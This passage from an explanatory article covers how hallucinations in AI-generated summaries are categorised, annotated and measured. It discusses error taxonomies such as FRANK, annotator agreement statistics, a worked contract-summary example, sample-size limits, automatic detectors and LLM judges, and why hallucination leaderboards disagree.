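| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to understand | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." | Neither |

Pagnoni and colleagues equate "out of article" with extrinsic hallucination, but the two don't match exactly, because other categories can also include words that aren't in the passage, such as "rejected". A wrong year is a circumstance error whether it comes from the passage, like "2014", or from elsewhere, like "2021" in Ji and colleagues' version of the example. Converting FRANK's counts into intrinsic and extrinsic ones therefore requires rereading the sentences.

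The researchers collected 2,250 summaries of 500 news articles, half from CNN and the Daily Mail and half from the BBC. They split the summaries into 4,942 sentences and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Three workers judged each sentence separately, with the rest of the summary in view. They decided whether it was wrong and, if so, chose one or more of the seven types or "other".

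Workers had to score at least 85% on a test before they could start. The researchers kept testing them with planted errors and blocked those who did badly. They blocked about 30% of workers before introducing bonuses for good work, and fewer than 10% afterwards.

By majority vote, 60% of the summaries contained at least one error. The rate was 43% for CNN and Daily Mail articles, where entity and coreference errors were the most common. For BBC articles it was 92%, mostly because of out-of-article and entity errors. All nine sets of summaries came from systems that are now obsolete, so these rates are only of historical interest.

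On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the workers scored 0.58 on whether a sentence was wrong. They scored only 0.39 on which type of error it contained, even though this figure covers only sentences that all three had called wrong.

Some of the confusion came from the scheme. Workers often disagreed about whether a sentence had a predicate error or an out-of-article error, because people differ on whether an article contains enough information about a relation to contradict it. When two workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in 69.7% of cases. Someone who has just read the article knows who "they" are and may not notice that the summary never mentions them.

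The majority verdict was more reliable than a single worker's. On a sample of 201 judgements, its agreement with an expert's verdict was 0.86. FRANK's counts of incorrect sentences are therefore more trustworthy than its breakdown of errors by type.

### More labels and what they cost

Newer schemes divide errors more finely. *From Tokens to Semantics* uses ten labels for summaries of financial text:

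- entity swap
- numerical error
- negation flip, such as reporting that a board approved a deal it had not approved
- temporal confusion
- causal fabrication
- unsupported inference
- detail fabrication
- merging claims
- omission of qualifiers
- over-generalisation

A language model applied these labels, so the study doesn't show how consistently people could.

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides errors in peer reviews of scientific papers into nine broad types, 55 subtypes and 200 finer types. For example, the type "number" includes the subtype "year discrepancy", which includes "citation year substitution". The researchers avoided disagreement over labels by having a language model insert errors of a chosen type into real reviews. People who label naturally occurring errors don't know the types in advance.

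The table adds the scheme that Zhou and colleagues use for legal agents and shows each scheme's closest labels for errors common in technical and legal summaries.

| Error | FRANK | Financial summaries | Peer reviews | Legal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted domain term | Predicate or entity | No close match | Context-based meaning error | Conceptual confusion |
| Invented specific | Out of article, entity or circumstance | Detail fabrication or numerical error | Number or entity | Source fabrication or fact fabrication |
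| Misattributed claim | Entity | Entity swap | Attribution failure | Party confusion, or citation–content misapplication |
| Dropped qualification | Circumstance, for a word like "probably" | Omission of qualifiers or over-generalisation | Temporal, overgeneralisation or hyperbole | Exception omission |

An extra label is useful if it leads to a different remedy. In FRANK, a wrong year and a missing "probably" are both circumstance errors. The financial scheme separates them, which helps because searching the source can expose the wrong year but not the missing word. Similarly, a publisher of contract summaries who finds many cases of "conceptual confusion" might add a glossary to the prompt, but a glossary wouldn't help with summaries that mix up the parties to a contract.

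*Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of summaries that cite their sources, adapted FRANK's error types but dropped the two that concern links between sentences. The shorter list suits a method that compares each statement with its cited passages, but it would miss a false "because" between two true statements.

Annotators usually agree less when they have more labels to choose from. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had experts label 4,000 answers that an Arabic language model gave to factual questions, and had research assistants review the labels. Agreement was 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 on which of five broad types it was, and 0.80 on which of 22 narrow types. One of the hardest distinctions was between an unsupported claim and an overly specific addition. A human audit in *HIVE* (2026), a study of error detection, also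 found less agreement on error types than on correctness. FaithBench's annotators agreed less when the grey labels were included.

Fine labels also leave few examples of each type. In the Arabic collection, logical errors made up 1.1% of 2,419 marked spans, or about 27 spans divided among three narrow types. People checking 1,161 real peer reviews for Lin and colleagues found 20 genuine errors. Even if each error had a different label, 180 of the 200 finest types would have no example.

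### Five choices before the count

Annotators first need a rule on true additions, because it determines what counts as an error. A list of borderline cases will help them more than a general definition. In the list by Bekhouche and colleagues, if the main answer is right but the supporting evidence is wrong, the annotator marks only the evidence. Equivalent dates in the Islamic and Gregorian calendars are not counted as errors. A list for contract summaries might cover rounded numbers and statutes that the contract doesn't name. Annotators can also tag true additions separately, as in RAGTruth.

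The second choice is the unit to judge, which can be a document, sentence, claim or span. Pagnoni and colleagues first had people rate whole summaries on a scale, but they switched to sentences because agreement was lower for whole summaries and the ratings didn't show where the errors were. Judging claims is more precise, but someone has to split the text into claims first, and every annotator should judge the same list.

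Spans show exactly where an error is, but people draw the boundaries differently. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, studied 154 model outputs, each marked by about eleven people. They compared each person's spans with the text that most of the others had marked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.29 when spans had to match exactly and 0.65 when partial overlap counted. In 22% of the pairs of annotations that differed, both people had marked the same number of spans, but one person's spans were longer and contained the other's.

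Belikova and Rykov therefore propose a score that gives full credit to any span lying inside a reference span. They also point out that marking a single character in each reference span earns a perfect score while covering only 3% of the text that should be marked. A study that reports this score should also report an overlap score. Instructions can also reduce the problem. Bekhouche and colleagues asked for spans that were "minimal but complete", long enough to identify the error but without correct text around it.

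The unit counted also affects how informative an error rate is. Zhou and colleagues report both *frequency*, the share of attempts with at least one error, and *density*, the average share of the applicable error types that occur in an attempt. In one set-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least one legal error in 87.9% of its attempts, but the density was 27.9%. Density ignores repeats of the same error type, so five invented statutes in an attempt count the same as one.

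The third choice, the label set, depends on what the count is for. "Supported" and "unsupported" are enough to decide whether to publish a summary. A team that wants to fix a summariser needs error types, but only those it would fix in different ways. The team can merge narrow types later, but to split a broad one it would have to read everything again.

The choice of annotators affects the error count. Trained crowd workers can check whether a news article gives a certain year, but a lawyer is more likely to notice "sublet" in place of "assign". Untrained readers can also mark too much. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), annotators marked spans in short summaries of longer descriptions as misleading, incorrect or impossible to check. Experts then reviewed 20 spans of each type and found no actual error in slightly over half of them, so an error rate based on the original marks would have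 been far too high.

The last choice is how to settle disagreements among annotators. Suppose that three annotators each notice 80% of the errors and wrongly mark 5% of the correct sentences, and that their mistakes are independent.

| A sentence counts as wrong if | Errors found | Correct sentences counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three mark it | 51% | 0.01% |
| At least two mark it | 90% | 0.7% |
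| At least one marks it | 99% | 14% |

Majority voting works well here, but real mistakes aren't independent. If one reader without legal training misunderstands "rescind", the other two probably will too. An expert can instead decide the disputed cases, as in the Arabic study, though this won't catch errors that everyone missed.

Researchers can also leave a disagreement unresolved. *Real-World Summarization* used a collection in which 30 people had judged each of 120 summaries, often disagreeing. For each summary, the researchers recorded the percentage who saw a hallucination. A summary that 40% of readers find misleading may well need rewording, even though a majority vote would pass it.

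### Measuring agreement

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each used every label as many times as before but assigned them at random. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same 100 sentences.

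| | Ben: unsupported | Ben: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: unsupported** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Ana: supported** | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

1. They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 sentences, so p<sub>o</sub> = 0.85.
2. By chance, both would choose "unsupported" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of sentences and "supported" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, so p<sub>e</sub> = 0.60.
3. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

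Kappa can be low even when the annotators nearly always agree. Suppose errors are rarer, so that Ana and Ben both mark the same 2 sentences and each marks 3 others alone. They agree on 94 of the 100 sentences, but mostly because almost every sentence is fine, so kappa is only 0.37.

FRANK had three annotators per sentence, so Pagnoni and colleagues used *Fleiss' kappa*, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, and got 0.58. They also report that 91% of individual verdicts matched the majority. That figure is higher partly because it can't fall below 67%. When three people choose between two options, at least two always agree. At 91%, all three agreed on about 73% of the sentences.

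*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement, and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled. Ana and Ben disagree on 15% of the sentences. Two labels drawn at random from their combined 200 would differ 40.1% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.15 / 0.401, or about 0.63. Alpha is almost the same as kappa here, but it also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others.

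Agreement also depends on how the annotators work. In *LongNovel*, two annotators reached an agreement of 0.902 on whether summaries of novels contained hallucinations, but they compared a faulty summary with a sound one. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), annotators saw each original text beside a version that might contain a planted error. Kappa was 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi. The research assistants in the Arabic question study reviewed labels that an expert had already chosen, which probably made them more likely to agree. FRANK's workers had none of this help, so its lower scores aren't evidence they were less careful.

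High agreement between annotators doesn't show that their labels are right, because annotators can share a mistake. For example, two annotators who both think "rescind" means "terminate" will give the same wrong label to a summary that swaps one word for the other.

### One contract clause, three error rates

The following clause is constructed:

> 12. The Supplier warrants the Pump for 24 months from delivery, except against frost damage. The Customer shall report any defect in writing, and the Supplier shall repair it at its own cost within 30 days of the report. If the Supplier fails to do so, the Customer may terminate this agreement. The Customer confirms that the Pump will carry only clean water.

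A system summarises it in five sentences:

1. The Supplier's warranty on the Pump starts on delivery and lasts 24 months.
2. The Customer must report defects in writing.
3. The Supplier must then repair them within 30 days, at its own cost.
4. If the Supplier fails to do so, the Customer may rescind the agreement by giving seven days' notice.
5. The warranty excludes frost damage, and the Supplier has confirmed that the Pump will carry only clean water.

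An annotator splits the summary into twelve claims and checks each one against the clause.

| Sentence | Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Supplier gives a warranty on the Pump. | Yes |
| 1 | The warranty starts on delivery. | Yes |
| 1 | The warranty lasts 24 months. | Yes |
| 2 | The Customer must report defects. | Yes |
| 2 | The report must be in writing. | Yes |
| 3 | The Supplier must repair reported defects. | Yes |
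| 3 | The Supplier has 30 days to do so. | Yes |
| 3 | The Supplier pays for the repair. | Yes |
| 4 | If the Supplier fails to do so, the Customer may rescind the agreement. | No |
| 4 | The Customer must give seven days' notice. | No |
| 5 | The warranty excludes frost damage. | Yes |
| 5 | The Supplier has confirmed that the Pump will carry only clean water. | No |

"Rescind" is a substituted domain term. Terminating a contract generally ends it from that point on, while rescinding it undoes it from the start. The Customer would then return the Pump and get the price back. The seven days' notice is an invented specific. The last error is a misattributed claim, because the Customer gave the confirmation. If dirty water ruins the Pump, a reader of the summary would look to the wrong party's promise.

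| Span | Kind of error | Intrinsic or extrinsic | FRANK type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rescind" | Substituted domain term | Extrinsic | Predicate |
| "by giving seven days' notice" | Invented specific | Extrinsic | Out of article |
| "the Supplier" (in sentence 5) | Misattributed claim | Intrinsic | Entity |

The same three errors give three different rates:

| Unit | Unsupported | Total | Error rate |
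|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Sentence | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Document | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All three rates are correct. A lawyer deciding whether to send a summary to a client needs the document rate, because one error is enough to hold the summary back. An editor estimating how much text needs correcting learns more from the sentence or claim rate.

Annotators could reasonably disagree about the FRANK type for "rescind". One might choose "predicate" because the word replaces "terminate", while another might choose "out of article" because the clause doesn't mention rescission. FRANK's workers often confused these two types. The choice between them changes the breakdown by type but none of the three rates.

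A third annotator, without legal training, might accept "rescind" as a paraphrase. The claim rate would then fall from 25% to 17%. The sentence rate would stay at 40%, because the invented notice period still makes sentence 4 wrong, and the document rate would stay at 100%. The coarser units are less sensitive to a missed error only when the same sentence or document contains another one.

### How many summaries to check

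If a law firm checks 50 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors, it can rule out only error rates above about 6%, by the usual 95% standard. If a share *p* of all the system's summaries contain an error, the chance that 50 random ones are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>, which is 36% for a true rate of 2% and 4.5% for a true rate of 6%.

This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean summaries. For 50 clean summaries it is 3/50, or 6%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. The estimate is also rough when the firm does find errors. If 5 of 50 summaries are faulty, the estimated rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. A sample this small can't show that a system with five faulty summaries is better than one with seven.

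Counting claims instead of summaries doesn't solve the problem. Fifty summaries with twelve claims each contain 600 claims, but the resulting figure of 3/600, or 0.5%, assumes that errors in different claims are independent. A system that confuses the Supplier with the Customer may get several claims wrong in one summary and none in the other 49.

A small sample can easily miss a rare problem. Lin and colleagues found 20 errors in 1,161 peer reviews. Even if each error was in a different review, only 1.7% of the reviews had one, and someone who read 50 of them at random would have had about a 42% chance of finding no errors.

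The sample also has to resemble the summaries people will use. FaithBench's deliberately hard cases would overstate the error rate of ordinary summaries, while a sample of short, simple contracts would miss errors that appear in long ones. A firm that handles both short and long contracts can sample each separately and report two error rates.

These calculations assume that annotators notice every error, but the experts at NASA Langley missed some in answers about their own papers. If the firm's reviewers notice only half of the faulty summaries, finding none in 50 is compatible with about 12% of summaries being faulty.

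## Counting errors automatically, and what current measurements show

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), medical experts needed about six minutes to check each claim. At that rate, checking the twelve claims in the contract summary above would take more than an hour. Researchers who compare dozens of models on thousands of documents use software instead. The software also makes mistakes, so the measured error rates depend on it as well as on the model.

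The valve data sheet from earlier, now with a temperature limit, shows what each method can miss:

> Valve KV-210 opens at 6 bar. Valve KT-350 opens at 9 bar. These pressures apply only below 40 °C.

### Matching words, names and numbers

The oldest method doesn't use the source at all. It compares the generated summary with a reference, which is a summary of the same document by a person. A common version, ROUGE-1, counts the words that the two have in common:

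ROUGE-1 = 2*m* / (*n*<sub>summary</sub> + *n*<sub>reference</sub>)

Here *m* is the number of matching words, and the two *n*s are the word counts of the texts. Suppose the reference reads "Valve KV-210 opens at 6 bar below 40 °C". A summary that changes 6 bar to 9 bar matches eight of the nine words and scores 16/18, or 0.89. A correct paraphrase, "KV-210 needs 6 bar to open when colder than 40 °C", matches only five words and scores 10/20, or 0.50.

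Word overlap also rewards additions that appear in the reference. If a BBC journalist's reference summary contains "2016" and the article doesn't, a summariser that adds the year gains a matching word.

A second method looks for the summary's names and numbers in the source:

share found = names and numbers in the summary that also appear in the source / all names and numbers in the summary

"KV-210 opens at 7 bar" scores one out of two and "KV-210 opens at 9 bar" scores two out of two, so a summariser can score 100% while giving the wrong pressure for every valve.

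The result also depends on what counts as a match. Software that searches the *Szepietowski* judgment for the whole amount "£4.5m" won't find it, but software that compares only the numbers will wrongly match it to "clause 4.5". Strict matching, however, wrongly rejects "0.6 MPa" when the source gives the same pressure as "6 bar".

### Entailment and question answering

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. To score a summary, the software pairs each summary sentence *y<sub>j</sub>* with every source sentence *s<sub>i</sub>*, keeps the highest probability, and averages these over the *m* sentences of the summary:

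score = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> max<sub>*i*</sub> P(*s<sub>i</sub>* entails *y<sub>j</sub>*)

This should catch "KV-210 opens at 9 bar", because no sentence in the data sheet entails it. But it misses a dropped qualification when the condition is in a separate sentence. For example, the first sentence of the data sheet fully entails "KV-210 opens at 6 bar", but the temperature limit comes two sentences later. A correct statement that combines two sentences can also fail, because neither sentence entails it alone.

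Averaging can also hide an error. If nine sentences score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the summary still averages 0.86. Reporting the lowest score as well would expose the bad sentence.

Some later detectors, such as AlignScore, compare sentences with longer passages (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). A longer passage helps if it contains both a condition and the statement it limits.

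Question answering works in three steps:

1. A model picks a detail in the summary, such as "9 bar", and writes a question that it answers: "At what pressure does KV-210 open?"
2. A model answers the same question from the source, in this case with "6 bar".
3. The software compares the two answers. The score is the share of questions with matching answers.

The method misses any detail that no question covers. It can also miss an error that the question itself repeats. In the contract summary, the Supplier confirms that the Pump will carry only clean water, but in the contract, the Customer confirms this. If the question is "What did the Supplier confirm about the Pump?", a model may answer "that it will carry only clean water" from either text, so the answers match and the error goes undetected.

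The table shows how these methods should treat four statements about the valves if every component works as intended.

| Generated text | Names and numbers | Entailment by sentence | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "KV-210 opens at 7 bar." Wrong | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| "KV-210 opens at 9 bar." Wrong | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| "KV-210 opens at 6 bar." Drops the temperature limit | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless a question asks about temperature |
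| "KT-350 opens at 3 bar more than KV-210." Correct | False alarm over "3 bar" | False alarm, because no single sentence supports it | Accepts it if the answering model subtracts |

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgments of faithfulness. Entailment scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the judgments, ROUGE-1 had 0.20, and question answering had 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The question-answering result is weak evidence of how well the method works today, because it depends on models that write and answer questions, and those models have improved greatly since then.

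### Checking claim by claim

Methods like *FActScore* split a text into claims and check each one against the evidence. Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026), in *CanLegalRAGBench*, use this formula for answers about Canadian law:

*G* = (1/|*A*|) Σ<sub>*a* ∈ *A*</sub> max<sub>*e* ∈ *E*</sub> Supp(*a*, *e*)

*A* is the set of claims in the answer, and *E* is the set of source passages. Supp(*a*, *e*) is 1 if passage *e* supports claim *a*, and 0 otherwise. The contract summary, with nine of its twelve claims supported, would score 0.75.

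Jung and colleagues use a version that penalises contradictions twice, multiplying the share of supported claims by one minus the share of contradicted claims. If one of the contract summary's three unsupported claims also contradicted the contract, the score would fall from 0.75 to 0.75 × 11/12, or 0.69.

Splitting a text into claims properly takes a lot of computation. Jung and colleagues have a language model split each sentence, restore the context of each claim, rewrite incomplete claims, and remove irrelevant or repeated ones. For a text with *S* sentences and *F* claims, this takes *S* + 3*F* + *S*′ model calls, where *S*′ is the number of sentences with more than one claim. The contract summary would need 5 + 36 + 5 = 46 calls before checking began.

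Splitting text into claims can introduce errors too. In one study, a sentence reported that "some studies" of melatonin had noted less harm from chemotherapy, but the extracted claim stated a general association "in some treatment settings". A checker would then judge a claim that the text didn't make. But doctors found that 96.4% of 469 extracted claims matched the meaning of their sentences.

Splitting a summary into claims doesn't always make detection more accurate. Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on whole summaries and on separate claims from four datasets. MiniCheck-RoBERTa, a small model trained for the task, scored 62.5% on whole summaries and 68.8% on claims. GPT-4o scored 76.6% on whole summaries and 73.0% on claims, though the prompts also differed. A strong model may do better when its input shows how the statements in a summary relate to each other.

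### Language models as judges

An LLM judge receives the source, the generated text and instructions, and returns a verdict. It can take into account a condition three pages away, which a sentence-by-sentence check can't. But it can also fail in less predictable ways, for example by accepting a true statement that the source doesn't contain.

Some tests combine several judges. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, which tests answers based on long documents, used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges in the version that Tamber and colleagues describe. Using judges from different developers limits the effect of any judge favouring its own answers.

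Combining several judge models can raise or lower accuracy. When Tamber and colleagues added three other models to their best judge and took a majority vote, balanced accuracy on one dataset fell from 84.0% to 80.2%. On another dataset, a vote among three models reached 88.0%, better than any of them alone. Voting helps when the judges make different mistakes and are about equally accurate.

### How accurate detectors are

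On the deliberately hard cases in the original 2024 *FaithBench* study, the best detectors had balanced accuracies near 50%, about what guessing would achieve. Tamber and colleagues later tested a wider range of detectors on whole summaries from four collections.

| Detector | AggreFact (summaries by older systems) | RAGTruth (news) | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a small trained detector | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
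| Bespoke-MiniCheck, a larger trained detector | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini as judge, with high reasoning effort | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

HHEM is at a disadvantage in the *FaithBench* column because that study used it to help find passages on which detectors disagreed. Tamber and colleagues left out the disputed "benign" and "questionable" summaries, which makes the task somewhat easier than in the original study.

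Before o3-mini judged a *FaithBench* summary, a method called FaithJudge gave it the nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people had marked in them. This raised balanced accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0%. The judge caught 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones.

FaithJudge needs human labels for other summaries of the same document. This suits a leaderboard, where every new model summarises the same articles. A law firm with a new contract has no labelled summaries of it, so the 84% figure doesn't apply to its work.

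General examples seem to help much less. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three examples of earlier mistakes, chosen at random, and its score hardly changed. Their test set, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers to questions about supplied documents. People labelled every sentence, and about 35% of the answers counted as hallucinated because they had at least one unsupported sentence.

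Without examples, the judge flagged 82.1% of the hallucinated answers, but only 60.1% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. Its F1 score, which combines these two numbers, was 0.694, the best of any detector tested. Flagging every answer would score about 0.52.

Detection was worse for long documents. The judge's F1 score was 0.71 when the source had fewer than 1,000 characters and 0.62 when it had more than 5,000. The score of a small model trained on labelled answers fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Five thousand characters is about 800 words, and almost any court judgment is longer than that. A detector called ReDeEP, which uses a model's attention, couldn't process 14% to 22% of the answers because their sources were too long.

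Two other results in the study affect how far to trust published accuracy figures:

- **Planted errors are easier to find.** A trained detector scored 0.996 on HaluEval, whose errors a model had made on instruction, but only 0.663 on the natural errors in TRIVIA+. Many tests of legal and technical checking use planted errors, so their detection rates may be too optimistic.
- **Labels from a language model flatter other language models.** The judge with three examples scored 0.692 against human labels and 0.929 against labels from an LLM. Those labels were right only 74.9% of the time, but the judge tended to make the same mistakes.

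People also find this work difficult. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels for a sentence.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer judges may do better. In 2026, Jung and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini whether a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of the research on a medical treatment, supported a claim about the treatment, contradicted it or did neither. The model agreed with two doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other, with average kappas of 0.51 and 0.52.

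More reasoning often made this judge worse. With all other settings the same, its score on that task fell from 0.837 without reasoning to 0.706 with more reasoning. The test had only about 120 claims, but the drop is a reason to test a judge's settings rather than choose the most expensive one.

### False alarms in law and medicine

A claim that a judge calls unsupported may be fine. Zhao and colleagues had three models answer 532 questions about Canadian law, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged between 20% and 29% of their claims unsupported. The researchers then examined 25 of these claims from each of two models:

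| Model and sources | False alarms | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, given passages from the relevant cases | About 42% | About 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the cases that its search found | 60% | 40% |

Most of the false alarms were introductions, conclusions or statements that combined information from several documents. For example, the judge rejected an opening sentence that said what the question was about, because no court decision contained it. It also rejected a statement that the outcome had to be decided case by case, which the model had inferred from decisions with different outcomes. The formula requires one passage to support each claim, so such statements often fail.

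The real errors were more serious. One answer presented a minority opinion in *Canada v. Vavilov* as binding law. Another changed "shall not" to "may not", and a third attributed a British Columbia Supreme Court decision to Yukon courts because the user had asked about Yukon.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that between 8% and 29% of claims are hallucinations. For the upper figure, they assume that every "unsupported" verdict is right. For the lower one, they multiply the lowest unsupported rate, 20%, by the lower share of unsupported verdicts that were real errors, 40%, but these two numbers come from different models. Multiplying each model's unsupported rate by its own share of real errors gives about 12% for Gemma and 9% for Gemini.

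Both estimates are rough. With 25 claims, a result of 40% is compatible with anything from about 21% to 61%. The researchers also examined only rejected claims, so they don't know how many errors the judge accepted, and the true rate could be above 29%.

One claim in the health study was that antibiotics do little to shorten "acute upper respiratory tract infections or acute rhinosinusitis" in children. The Cochrane review found no benefit for the common cold or for "persisting acute purulent rhinitis" in children or adults. Both doctors accepted the claim, but GPT-5.4 mini rejected it. Its stated reasons were that the review did not clearly mention rhinosinusitis and that it measured whether symptoms persisted, not their "longer-term" duration.

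The objection about the condition has some basis. Rhinitis affects the lining of the nose, while rhinosinusitis also affects the sinuses, and a checker has to detect differences like this to catch substituted domain terms. But the doctors judged the conditions close enough for the review's finding to apply. Telling the judge to be more lenient about terms might remove such false alarms, but it could also make it accept "sublet" for "assign". A glossary of interchangeable terms would be safer.

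### From a detector's count to an error rate

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Let *p* be the true share of faulty summaries, *s* the share of faulty summaries that the detector flags, and *f* the share of sound ones that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = *s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

FaithJudge flagged 81.3% of the faulty *FaithBench* summaries and 13.3% of the sound ones. If a detector did equally well on ordinary summaries, the results would look like this:

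| True error rate | Share flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 24% |
| 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 34% | 72% |

A model with twice as many errors as another, 10% instead of 5%, would look only slightly worse. Solving the formula for *p* gives a correction:

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

A firm can estimate *s* and *f* by having people check a random sample of its own summaries, including some that the detector did not flag. It shouldn't use values from a published test, because they change with the documents. For example, FaithJudge flags only about 6% of the best models' answers on its full leaderboard, which would be impossible if it wrongly flagged 13% of all sound answers.

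### Rates for recent models

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, runs a leaderboard of summarisers. It works as follows:

1. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The prompt allows only information from the passage, forbids inference, and limits the summary to 20% of the article's length.
2. Vectara's commercial detector, a version of HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.
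3. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries below 0.5. Refusals to summarise don't count, but the leaderboard reports how often a model answers.

The articles cover ten subjects, including law, medicine and technology. About half are complex, such as a reference manual explaining how an electronic device's pin settings determine how it starts up. Models made more errors on complex articles than simple ones, and generally more on long articles than short ones.

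When this version of the leaderboard started in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model that had just come out, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%. The leaderboard has changed since then, and dev.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* reports that it covered more than 100 models in May 2026.

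FaithJudge's leaderboard uses fewer documents, but its detector is given human examples. It tests models on summarising articles, answering questions from supplied passages, and describing businesses from structured data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4.1 at 11.94%.

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tests summaries of full court cases, which are longer than the documents in either leaderboard. Twelve models summarised 100 American civil rights cases of roughly 32,000 to 512,000 tokens each. Software compared their summaries with ones by legal experts, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the judge's name and the terms of any settlement.

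The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% (the share of checklist details in its summaries that matched the expert's summary) and a recall of 55.3% (the share of the expert's details that it included). It almost always gave the right filing date but usually left out the terms of settlements. Ten of the twelve models had a precision at least 10 points higher than their recall, so omission was the bigger problem for them.

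The remaining 33% is not a hallucination rate, because precision also falls when a model reports a detail that is in the court documents but that the expert left out. The Canadian study suggests that the difference can be large. Of 25 claims missing from an expert's answer, Zhao and colleagues classed only two as hallucinations. Most of the others were too detailed or irrelevant.

Dou and colleagues also had models go through each case one section at a time, updating the checklist after each section. Recall rose by an average of 28 points over the best models' summaries, but the method also made more errors because wrong entries from early sections tended to stay on the list.

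| Measurement | What it counts | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, late 2025 | Summaries with a hallucination | HHEM | 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro |
| FaithJudge, 2025 | Summaries, answers and descriptions with a hallucination | o3-mini with human-labelled examples | 6.3% to 20.7% for the models on the poster |
| Zhao and colleagues | Unsupported claims in legal answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% to 29%, including many false alarms |
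| Dou and colleagues | Checklist details that match an expert's summary | Open-weight models | 66.6% precision for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Jung and colleagues | Claims in health answers that match a Cochrane review, and the review's claims that the answer covers | GPT-5.4 mini | Combined score of 0.411 for GPT-6.1 Sol |

The last row, which includes the newest model, measures something other than faithfulness to a source. The models had to find research on the web, and the software blocked the Cochrane review that contained the answer. A model could correctly report every study it read and still get a low score because it missed the studies that mattered.

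### Why rankings disagree

The choice of judge can change a model's rate by more than the difference between models. Tamber and colleagues had three judges count errors in the same 511 answers from each of three models:

| Model that wrote the answers | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
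| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash has an error rate of 6% or 14%, depending on the judge. Llama 4 Maverick came last under every judge, but the order of Gemini and o3-mini varied. There is no obvious sign of self-preference, since Gemini and o3-mini each ranked the other ahead of itself, though Gemini put o3-mini only slightly ahead.

How models compare also depends on the mix of tasks. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, GPT-3.5 Turbo had 76 hallucinated answers and GPT-4o, a stronger model, had 81. On summaries alone, they had 45 and 44. GPT-4o had more overall because it made more errors when describing businesses from structured data, with 30 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 23.

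Some differences between models are too small to be meaningful. On the poster, the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are 6.26% and 6.65%, a difference of two answers out of 511 (32 versus 34).

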